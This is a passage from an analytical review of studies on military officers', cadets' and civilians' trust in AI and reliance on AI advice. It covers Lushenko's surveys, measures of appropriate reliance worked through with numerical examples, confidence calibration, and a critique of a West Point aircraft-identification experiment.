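The reply is weaker for regulation. One respondent wanted international oversight to ensure compliance with international law, which is a concern about legality. Lushenko suggests another motive, that international rules may spread the blame when AI kills civilians. An officer who feels protected from blame has a reason to accept a system even if he doubts that it works. Lushenko also found that officers who favoured congressional approval trusted AI more (0.14, significant at the 10 per cent level), and he suggests a similar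 explanation. But this is only a correlation, because he asked officers for their views on congressional approval after the profiles instead of varying it at random.

Officers' training in the law of war may also help explain why they respond to regulation when civilians do not. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"*, Kreps, George, Lushenko and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier conjoint experiment with members of the American public, and Lushenko reports that regulation made no difference to respondents' support for AI. This explanation leaves open whether officers see regulation as evidence that a system works or as valuable in itself.

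A researcher could settle much of this by asking two questions where Lushenko asked one. Zwald and colleagues did this in three survey experiments with a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much of the work a human or a machine controlled, then measured trust in the system's reliability separately from interpersonal trust. They also measured support for the use of force and how much people blamed a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. Moving from full human control to full machine autonomy had little effect on trust in reliability, but it reduced both interpersonal trust and blame of the operator.

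Lushenko's officers also trusted fully autonomous systems less, by 0.09. If they resemble the public, most of that drop concerns interpersonal trust, which his definition excludes, and hardly any concerns reliability. But officers may differ, since many have seen automation fail and might expect worse performance without a human. A single rating cannot distinguish these possibilities. Zwald and colleagues' finding on blame also fits the officer's comment asking for greater precision from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

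### Battlefield or war room

Lushenko presents his results as evidence about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions, such as whether to use force or escalate a crisis. But his scenario describes the Army adopting a technology with a platform, a level of precision and a purpose such as strikes. It does not ask officers to imagine a president or general receiving advice, and most of them probably pictured something like a drone. His summary for the Modern War Institute, which draws on the same survey and some of the same comments, describes the results as about trust in AI "on the battlefield".

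Lushenko defends the wider reading by pointing to the officers' jobs. They have to fit tactical operations into campaign plans that serve strategic aims, so they may judge AI by similar standards at every level. That is possible, but he also cites research in which servicemembers distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. Some of the attributes also hardly make sense for AI that gives advice, and it is unclear what "maximum precision" would mean for software that recommends a naval blockade. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt his reading could rerun the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

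*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) describes another experiment that Lushenko had run at the same two colleges in the same month. Officers read either one of four scenarios, which combined tactical or strategic decisions with human or machine oversight, or a baseline that specified neither the level of decision-making nor the type of oversight. Trust was 18.8 per cent below the baseline when AI was used for strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent below it when humans oversaw the strategic AI. Officers did prefer human oversight, as Lushenko emphasises, but even with it they trusted strategic AI less than AI whose role was unspecified. This survey is better evidence than the conjoint experiment of how officers feel about using AI for strategic decisions, though each officer rated only one scenario.

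Lushenko acknowledges other limits of the conjoint experiment. It took place once, so it cannot show how trust changes as officers gain experience or as AI improves. It also did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. Random assignment produced some strange profiles, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko argues that these resemble the uncertainty of military planning, but that uncertainty comes from missing information, not from information that makes no sense. An officer who sees such a profile may ignore the odd attribute or invent a story to explain it, and either would affect her rating.

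### Supporting systems they do not trust

The second survey also asked officers how much they supported each use of AI. Support and trust differed most for what Lushenko calls minotaur warfare, in which machines direct human soldiers in combat. (The name reverses the more familiar "centaur", in which the human is in charge.) Officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Kreps and colleagues had proposed the name "trust paradox" for cases in which people's willingness to use AI exceeds their trust in it.

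Lushenko thinks officers expect AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which military leaders believe will decide future wars. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko adds that the military has "enculturated" senior officers to support capabilities they don't trust.

The survey shows that officers can support adopting a technology while doubting it. This fits poorly with a definition that makes trust a decision to use the technology, although it doesn't contradict it outright, because supporting adoption is a little different from using a system oneself. The officers' position may be reasonable, since an unreliable system can still be worth having if the enemy is fast and the alternative is slow. In his article on this survey, Lushenko defined trust as a belief that a technology will reliably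 perform as expected "in pursuit of shared goals". This definition fits his survey questions better because it leaves out the decision to use the technology, although officers could disagree about whether a machine shares their goals.

The two surveys seem to give conflicting results about arms races. In the second, officers who thought the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were doing so tended to trust AI more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a technology made no difference. The conjoint result is better evidence about causes, because officers who worry about an arms race probably differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as general enthusiasm for technology.

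### Cadets and officers in other countries

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the conjoint experiment to the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets gave over 4,000 ratings. They trusted the AI systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission.

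Both groups read the same descriptions of precision, so the cadets did not necessarily expect the systems to be more accurate. They may have been satisfied with less accuracy. A commander told only that cadets trust AI more might wrongly conclude that they overestimate it and order a course on error rates they already know and accept. The comparison also can't show whether the difference is generational, since cadets are younger than war college students but also lower in rank and less experienced. Surveying the same cadets again in ten years would help answer this.

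In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) question the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. In a later article, Lushenko writes that their results agree with his finding that servicemembers do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In the podcast, he says that cadets can be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions. It is not obvious that they should be, since the systems may not deserve that trust. Sparrow, a philosopher, warns against deferring to "digital natives", because people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it than they should be.

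Evidence from outside the United States is thinner than Lushenko suggests. He cites *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) as a sign that senior British officers judge AI by much the same factors at every level of war. The study does not measure trust in AI, so it cannot show that his results hold in Britain. It concerns technology that takes people's physical or mental performance beyond normal human limits. Miron, Sattler and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel, who judged the importance and appropriateness of nine ethical principles. One of these, international law, overlaps with Lushenko's attributes. Others, such as informed consent, matter a great deal for a drug given to soldiers but very little for software that ranks targets.

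Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 about the ethics of AI in cyber and conventional warfare. They asked whether its use is acceptable, but an officer may consider a system acceptable and still expect it to fail.

The strongest evidence from another country comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, about twenty times as many as in Lushenko's sample. The experiments used a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting to test how it affected participants' combat decisions. Participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. Commenters on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the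 study, note that both experiments compared the AI with human analysts.

Lushenko's experiment has no such comparison, so his officers might have given the same low rating to any weapon that killed more than 1,000 civilians, with or without AI. When participants respond worse to an AI's recommendation than to a human analyst's for the same kind of strike, the difference must have something to do with the AI. The Israeli results therefore support one part of Lushenko's findings, that the risk to civilians affects how military personnel see AI in particular.

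The strikes were imaginary, and one of the blog's readers wondered whether participants were more careful because researchers were watching, given reports that operators in the war in Gaza approved some AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. It is also hard to tell whether the aversion was a mistake without knowing which recommendations were right.

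## How calibration is computed from behaviour

Many researchers who study civilians set tasks with known answers so they can tell which of an AI's recommendations are right. They then count how often people follow right and wrong recommendations. Unlike trust ratings, these counts use the same units as the AI's accuracy.

The counts measure reliance, not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues devised two measures of appropriate reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), which have been used in many later studies.

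### Decide, see the advice, decide again

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. For example, an analyst says whether a drone image shows a rocket launcher, sees the software's answer, and then keeps or changes her own. The method comes from research on how people take advice from one another.

A researcher cannot tell how the software's advice affected an analyst without knowing the answer she gave before seeing it. If her final answer and the advice are both "launcher", she may have followed the software or recognised the launcher herself. Schemmer and colleagues think there is an ethical difference between an analyst who gives up a right answer after wrong advice and one who would have been wrong anyway. They therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree.

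Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, criticise this protocol because in many real decisions nobody makes a separate judgement before the AI gives its advice, and because people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. For example, an air-defence operator who sees every track already labelled has no first answer to record. Researchers can still count how often he accepts right and wrong labels, but not how often the labels changed his mind.

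### Two users who switch equally often

Suppose two analysts, User A and User B, each judge 100 images as "launcher" or "no launcher". Working alone, the software gets 80 right and each analyst gets 60. Each analyst's first answer matches the software's on 60 images, of which both get 50 right and 10 wrong. The analyst and the software disagree on the other 40, where the software is right on 30 and the analyst on 10.

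User A switches to the software's answer on 18 of the 30 images where the software is right and on 4 of the 10 where it is wrong. User B switches on 13 of the 30 and 9 of the 10. Neither user changes an answer that the software confirms.

| Measure | How to compute it | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 82/100 = 0.82 | 82/100 = 0.82 |
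| Switching rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements | 22/40 = 0.55 | 22/40 = 0.55 |
| Over-reliance | Switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements where the AI is wrong | 4/10 = 0.40 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Under-reliance | Refusals of right advice ÷ disagreements where the AI is right | 12/30 = 0.40 | 17/30 = 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance | The person's errors corrected after right advice ÷ all her errors that met right advice | 18/30 = 0.60 | 13/30 = 0.43 |
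| Relative self-reliance | The person's right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all her right answers that met wrong advice | 6/10 = 0.60 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Right final answers | Out of 100 | 50 + 18 + 6 = 74 | 50 + 13 + 1 = 64 |

User B ends up with ten fewer right answers than User A, although the first two rows are the same for both. A researcher who counted only agreement or switching would therefore wrongly conclude that they trust the software equally and use it equally well. User B also does worse than someone who switched at random on 22 of the 40 disagreements, who would get 71 right on average. Something about the images seems to make her more likely to switch to the software's answer when it is wrong. For instance, the software might mistake fuel trucks for launchers, and they might look like launchers to her too once she has read the label.

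Schemmer and colleagues' two measures are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In a yes-or-no task, each is 1 minus the corresponding error rate in the two rows above, so they add no new information. Tasks with more options are more complicated because the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested advice from language models on numerical estimates and on multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. It counted switching from a bad estimate to a less bad one as good reliance. On the multiple-choice questions, every wrong option was equally wrong, so following wrong advice always counted as over-reliance.

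### Three figures for the same user

Researchers disagree about which cases count as over-reliance and what to divide them by. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance.

Ten studies use what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. On this view, a user who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice has over-relied, even if she gave the same answer before she saw the advice. Another ten use the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the user's initial answer differs from the advice. The remaining two use the "dominance" view, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or detrimental. Its labels can be confusing, because a user who drops a wrong answer for the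 AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance" on this view but "correct AI reliance" on the appropriateness view.

User A's score depends heavily on this choice. The software gives wrong advice on 20 images. She had already made the same mistake on ten of these and switches to it on four more, so on the traditional view she over-relies on 14 of 20, or 0.70. Dividing her four bad switches by the ten disagreements in which the software is wrong, as in the table above, gives 0.40. Dividing them by all 40 disagreements, as in the formula in the review's appendix, gives 0.10. All three calculations are correct, but someone who found 0.70 in one study and 0.10 in another could easily conclude that the first system was seven times as dangerous. The jingle fallacy therefore applies to measures of behaviour as well as attitudes.

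Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used novices, mostly crowd workers, rather than people who do the task for a living. Seven used a simulated AI, and twenty used the two-step protocol, at least in part. The tasks included identifying birds, spotting fake hotel reviews and finding a way through a maze. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Some military experiments use similar measures, and the formulas work as well for soldiers as for crowd workers. But there is no reason to expect the same scores from soldiers as from crowd workers, who lose a few cents at most for misidentifying a bird.

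### Losses that a user could have avoided

User A compares well with User B, but she gets 74 right and the software alone gets 80, so she would have done better by accepting every recommendation. The software is right in three quarters of the disagreements, so a user with equal scores for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance needs more than 0.75 on both to outperform it.

A user who always accepts the AI's advice gets a relative self-reliance of zero, the worst possible score. But Schemmer and colleagues point out that always accepting is the best policy when the AI is more accurate than she is and its errors are random. A low score can therefore mean that a user is gullible, or that she has correctly noticed she can't spot the AI's mistakes.

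To tell these apart, a researcher has to know how well anyone could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares users with an imaginary, perfectly rational person who makes the best possible use of the available information. The baseline is the better of the scores that the human and the AI achieve alone, which is 80 here. The benchmark is the rational person's average score when choosing between the human's answer and the AI's on each image.

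Suppose the only useful clue is whether an image was taken by day or at night. Of the 40 disagreements, 22 concern day images, on which the software is always right. The other 18 concern night images, on which the software is right 8 times and the analyst 10. The rational person follows the software by day and the analyst at night, which gives 22 + 10 = 32 right answers in the disagreements and 82 overall, with 18 errors. User A makes 26 errors and User B makes 36, so they could have avoided 8 and 18 respectively.

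Guo and colleagues divide the avoidable loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. In this example the rational person switches 22 times, as often as Users A and B, so all of A's and B's loss is discrimination loss. A third person, User C, switches on only 12 images, all taken by day. She gets 50 + 12 + 10 = 72 right, nearly the same as User A, but she never switches on the wrong cases, so her loss of 10 is all reliance loss. User A needs to learn that the software is weak at night, while User C needs to accept its advice more often by day.

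Reliance loss can be much the smaller part of the avoidable loss even when people rely on an AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with this help than either humans or the AI did alone. They also followed the AI more often than the rational person would have, and Bansal and others had suspected over-reliance. But this reduced their performance very little. Most of their avoidable loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would probably have made almost no difference.

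The benchmark is hard to compute because each question in a real experiment may be unique, so nobody knows what a rational person could have inferred from it. The main reanalysis treats every outcome in the data as knowable, which counts some bad luck as poor judgement. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and report the same conclusions. In another experiment they reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little by combining the participants' answers with the AI's. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing people improving on the AI, whatever help they got.

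A decision-theoretic measure can also weight some errors more heavily than others. Suppose that in all 40 disagreements the software says "launcher", the analyst's first answer is "no launcher", and a strike follows if she switches. Accepting every software answer leads to 10 wrong strikes and no missed launchers. User A causes 4 wrong strikes and misses 12 launchers. If a wrong strike is more than twice as bad as a missed launcher, User A does better than the software alone, although she gets fewer answers right. Somebody has to decide how bad each error is, which is a moral and military judgement.

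Accuracy alone can also make people look more discerning than they are. Suppose an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, as in an example from Schoeffer and colleagues. If people accept its yes-or-no advice at random half the time, they get 50 per cent right. If a new feature persuades them to accept it 90 per cent of the time, still at random, they get 66 per cent right (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30), even though they are no better at telling when the AI is wrong.

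Explanations may raise overall appropriate reliance without making people better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7 per cent) and without them (40.0 per cent). The study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

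### Whether trust ratings predict reliance

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way. For instance, researchers have linked the number of times a user follows an AI's advice to both. In a typical test of calibrated trust, they make the AI more or less trustworthy and check whether the user's reliance changes to match. This is a problem when trust and reliance don't move together.

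Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured the two separately in *Adjust for Trust*. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 problems each, with advice from a simulated AI. After every problem they learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. This rating is close to Lushenko's idea of trust, because it concerns the AI's performance and leaves out morality.

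The higher the last rating, the more often people switched to the AI's answer on the next problem. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Some of that caution may have been reasonable, since the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time without help and the AI 71 per cent. Still, the AI displayed an accurate confidence figure with each answer, which gave them some way to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

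Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95. This exaggerates how well trust predicts what a particular person will do, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust before comparing switching rates. Pooling averages out most of the differences between people and between problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared each participant's questionnaire score with how often that participant followed an AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A commander who surveys a battalion may learn roughly how much it will rely on a system, but much less about how much any one soldier will.

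Srinivasan and Thomason then made the AI adapt to the user's trust rating. When the rating fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When it rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. In these periods of low and high trust, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38 per cent and accuracy rose by up to 20 per cent. Giving reasons all the time worked less well, and it made the doctors less accurate when the reasons supported the AI's answer. A forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

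The approach also worked with a real language model. When their trust was below 5 or above 8, laypeople answered 67.8 per cent of the science questions correctly if the model adapted to their trust, and 58.4 per cent if it did not. However, each condition had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

An AI can adapt to people's trust only if it can detect it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their five methods did well, scoring 0.5 or less for detecting low or high trust on a scale where 1 is perfect. Observing behaviour therefore cannot replace asking people, at least with methods this simple. But a crew under attack cannot rate its trust after every target, and it rarely learns straight away whether the advice was right. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that most real settings lack immediate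 feedback.

### Accurate confidence figures

"Calibration" has another meaning in machine learning. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on about 80 of every 100 days for which the model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. An officer might reasonably expect people to make better use of a system whose confidence figures are accurate.

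Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested how people respond to a model's predicted probabilities. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Everyone judged 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the model. Different groups saw different versions of the probabilities.

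Calibrating the model reduced the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. People's decisions followed the calibrated figures about as closely as the uncalibrated ones. Trust ratings also hardly differed, except that people trusted a version with random outcomes less.

Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, which describes how people judge risks. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If they treat a stated 90 per cent as 80, the corrected display shows 90 when the model's figure is 80. Decisions followed the model significantly more closely with calibration and this correction than with calibration alone. Trust ratings still did not change, so a researcher who relied on a questionnaire would have missed the effect.

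Whether the correction improved anyone's decisions is less clear. Following a forecast more closely helps only when the forecast is better than the person's own judgement. Participants in the rain experiment had no other information about the day, but those in the loan experiment could see the borrower's details and might have had good reasons to disagree. The corrected display is also no longer calibrated, so it would mislead a staff officer who is good at reading probabilities, and she might well trust the system less once she found out.

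### Reasons for relying, and answers nobody knows

These counts cannot show why a person followed the advice. User B may switch 22 times because she trusts the software, because she is tired, or because her commander wants high agreement.

Whether people rely on software can also depend on their self-confidence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) asked participants how many answers they thought they had got right and subtracted the true number. An analyst who gets 60 of 100 images right but believes she gets 90 may refuse the software's advice, even if she correctly believes it gets 80. Her trust in the software is calibrated, but a researcher who saw only her refusals would probably record that she trusts it too little.

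Researchers can also mistake a moral choice for an error. Suppose an analyst agrees with the AI that an image shows a launcher but answers "no launcher" because the launcher is beside a school and she fears a strike. A researcher who scores her answer only against whether a launcher was there will count it as under-reliance. It would be better to ask analysts separately what the object is and whether to attack it.

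All the measures also require someone to know the right answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss tests of whether a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. These tests summarise past cases, so a person cannot use them to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. If the right answer were available at that moment, nobody would need the AI. Ferrario and colleagues add that a good average can hide failures in particular groups of cases, and that these tests do not account for the time and effort the cooperation takes.

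Benk and Sokol go further and argue that many decisions have no right answer. They describe a hiker whose AI correctly identifies the shorter of two paths. She takes it, is caught in a storm with no trees for shelter, and slips and injures her head. Her reliance was appropriate if the question was which path was shorter, but she may have needed to ask whether to walk on at all. In their view, calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the options and outcomes are known, and researchers wrongly apply it to "large-world" problems, in which even the goals may be unclear. This resembles Pfaff's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Better formulas don't remove the difficulty, because Guo and colleagues' framework also assumes that someone knows the value of each outcome.

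The objection seems right for campaign plans, but it hardly weakens the case for using these measures when the task is identifying vehicles. Benk and Sokol would rather judge whether people structured a decision well and chose a suitable strategy. They admit that few people would call the hiker's choice a success after her injury, however good her reasoning was.

In war, the correct answer may never be known even when one exists, and whether anyone learns it can depend on the decision itself. Suppose again that the software recommends a strike in all 40 disagreements and User A approves 22. Investigators may later inspect the wreckage and find that 18 of those strikes hit launchers. Nobody inspects the other 18 sites, so nobody learns that 12 of them also had launchers. The investigators could report that 82 per cent of the strikes she approved were right, but they could not compute her relative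 AI reliance or relative self-reliance, because both also depend on whether the sites she spared had launchers.

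## Target-identification experiments with cadets, soldiers and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave a target-identification task with known answers to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in algorithms is better calibrated, but the experiment cannot really show this.

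### The aircraft task

Respondents decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judge by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds, they have no time limit and learn after each round whether they were right. They then have 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten further rounds. The features are partly hidden in the first five of these, and one is completely hidden in the last five.

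In most rounds, a supposed team member offers advice after the respondent answers, and the respondent can then keep or change the answer. The survey randomly varies whether this adviser is a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the advice is right, and whether the adviser is described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as "still undergoing testing". In about one round in nine, there is no advice and no chance to change the answer.

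The cadets took the survey in May 2025. All were enrolled in a compulsory course on international relations, and those who finished the survey earned a tiny bonus towards their mark. The public's answers come from a 2022 survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. For the comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

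To count errors, they used only the five easier rounds, in which a respondent could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
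| Predicted chance of following wrong advice when the AI gives it | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of those rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |
| Reported switching rate, well-tested adviser (human or AI) | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Reported switching rate, adviser still in testing (human or AI) | 0.046 | 0.114 |

The two rows on wrong advice differ because one divides by all rounds with AI advice and the other only by rounds in which that advice was wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of their 516 easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Dividing 20 by about 258 gives about 8 per cent, close to the 8.3 per cent that Kahn and colleagues calculate with a statistical model. The same correction for the public gives 18 per cent. The larger figures are more useful to a commander, who wants to know what happens when the system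 is wrong.

### Most of the "aversion" was agreement

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to be less averse to algorithms than the public. They report that the two groups were about equally averse, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Neither result holds up because of the way they appear to have counted cases.

A respondent was counted as following the AI's advice only if she switched her answer to match it. Someone who correctly answers "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps her answer has not switched, so she seems to count as rejecting correct advice. A respondent who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would then be "averse" in every round where the AI's advice was right.

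The numbers make sense only if they include such rounds. The AI gave cadets correct advice in about 258 of the easier rounds, and the study counts 229 of these as aversion. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in every one of them, and so right in at most 11 per cent of the 258 rounds, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

Real refusals must be much rarer than the published figure of about 45 per cent for each group. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been in practice, the cadets would have disagreed with correct advice in about 59 rounds and the public in about 382. Even if they had refused the advice in all of those rounds, aversion could not exceed 11 per cent of rounds for the cadets and 24 per cent for the public. The real rates could be similar or very different, and the published figure does not show which. This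 matters because Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them readier to accept good advice, when the cadets may well be readier to accept it.

The same reasoning makes the cadets look better at resisting wrong advice. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's. If both groups were as accurate in the main task as in practice, the cadets abandoned about 10 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them (20 of 199), while the public abandoned about 35 per cent (143 of 414). These are rough estimates because practice had no time limit, but the gap between the groups is probably wider than in the published figures.

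A smaller problem is that the switching rates in Kahn and colleagues' text are about half those in their tables (0.065 against 0.14 for cadets, and 0.116 against 0.23 for the public), and they do not explain why. The most likely reason is that they divided the switches in each condition by the rounds in all conditions. The public's rates for AI advice (0.121) and human advice (0.111) add up to almost exactly 0.23, and the cadets' rates add up to roughly 0.14. The original survey also found switching rates of about 16 to 25 per cent, which fits the tables better than the text. If this explanation is right, the cadets switched about 17 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 9 per cent for one still in testing, and the comparison between the two stays the same.

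### Are the cadets better calibrated?

Whether the cadets' trust was calibrated depends on how accurate the advice was. Half of the possible kinds of advice were right and half were wrong, however the adviser was described. On a question with two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so anyone who knew its accuracy would ignore it. A cadet who gets 77 per cent right alone would drop to 50 per cent by accepting all of it.

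A participant who never changes an answer therefore gets the best score for resisting wrong advice, whether she is discerning or just stubborn. Judging by the tables, the cadets switched answers about 60 per cent as often as the public overall. If the cadets had differed only in being more reluctant to change any answer, their rate of following wrong advice would have been about 60 per cent of the public's 18.2 per cent, or 11 per cent. Their actual rate was lower, at 8.3 per cent, but general reluctance could still explain most of the difference between the groups.

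The best evidence that the cadets were not merely stubborn is that they switched nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. An officer should care whether a system has been tested, so the cadets responded sensibly to what they knew. But the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets' extra confidence in it was therefore not calibrated, although one could call it justified because they had a reason for it. The earlier case of a battalion whose contractor secretly changes the software is similar.

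Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) says that cadets looked at "the tool's own confidence indicators", but the AI in the experiment displayed none. A cadet who heeds a sentence about testing may or may not be good at reading the confidence figure beside a particular target.

A better test would match each adviser's accuracy to its description. The well-tested adviser could be right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Respondents would then lose points for trusting the first too little, as a stubborn cadet would, or the second too much.

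*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) also reports experiments with random advice, in this case from a robot. The advice reduced participants' accuracy in identifying threats by about 20 per cent in both experiments. People whose first answer was wrong were less confident and changed it more readily, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be mistaken. Participants were also less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than of an enemy. Kahn and colleagues pool the two kinds of reversal, so readers cannot tell how many of their 20 errors would have let an enemy aircraft pass and how many would have shot down a friendly one, a difference that would matter to a commander.

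### Other differences between the groups

Cadets did much better than the public during practice, and skill alone could explain much of the difference between the groups' results. The public scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart can reasonably accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. When that advice is wrong, the study counts her acceptance as automation bias, although she may have judged her own ability correctly.

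Skill might explain why only the cadets paid attention to the descriptions. In the nine-country survey, people with low practice scores switched about equally often for both kinds of AI adviser. People with perfect scores switched about 20 per cent of the time for the well-tested AI and 16 per cent for the other. They were civilians, so responding this way doesn't require military training.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. That makes skill a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Five practice rounds measure skill poorly, since someone who guesses will get at least three right half the time, so adjusting for practice scores removes only part of the effect of skill.

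The surveys are also three years apart, and people used AI tools much more by 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is convincing for the initial answers but weaker for the decision to accept an AI's advice, because someone who has caught a chatbot inventing facts may become more careful with any AI. Repeating the survey with the public today would be a simple way to test this.

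The groups also differ by country, which the adjustment does not account for. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, including China, Russia and Japan. A comparison with American students of the same age would be more informative, and one with students who applied to West Point but did not enroll would be better still.

If the cadets really are better at handling wrong advice, the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may be responsible, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives little support for the role of AI exposure. Cadets scored much higher on AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25), but that index did not predict who followed wrong advice. Basic training, practice making decisions under pressure or the academy's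 selection of applicants could matter more. Testing cadets when they arrive at West Point and again when they leave would help separate the effects of selection and training.

Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The study is even weaker evidence about experienced sergeants, who have had more time to learn which equipment fails.

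### Nearly the same trust, different behaviour

The cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public's was 0.59. Kahn and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the table for that test includes each respondent ten times, once for each round. Counting each person once would reduce the test statistic from 5.5 to about 1.7, just short of the usual threshold for significance. They say their results are consistent when they aggregate by respondent, but this difference looks borderline at best.

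The public followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets, although a researcher who had only these trust scores would expect the two groups to rely on AI about equally, or the cadets to rely on it slightly more. Trust scores also did not predict whether people in the combined sample followed wrong advice, but that analysis covered only 870 rounds and could easily have missed a modest effect.

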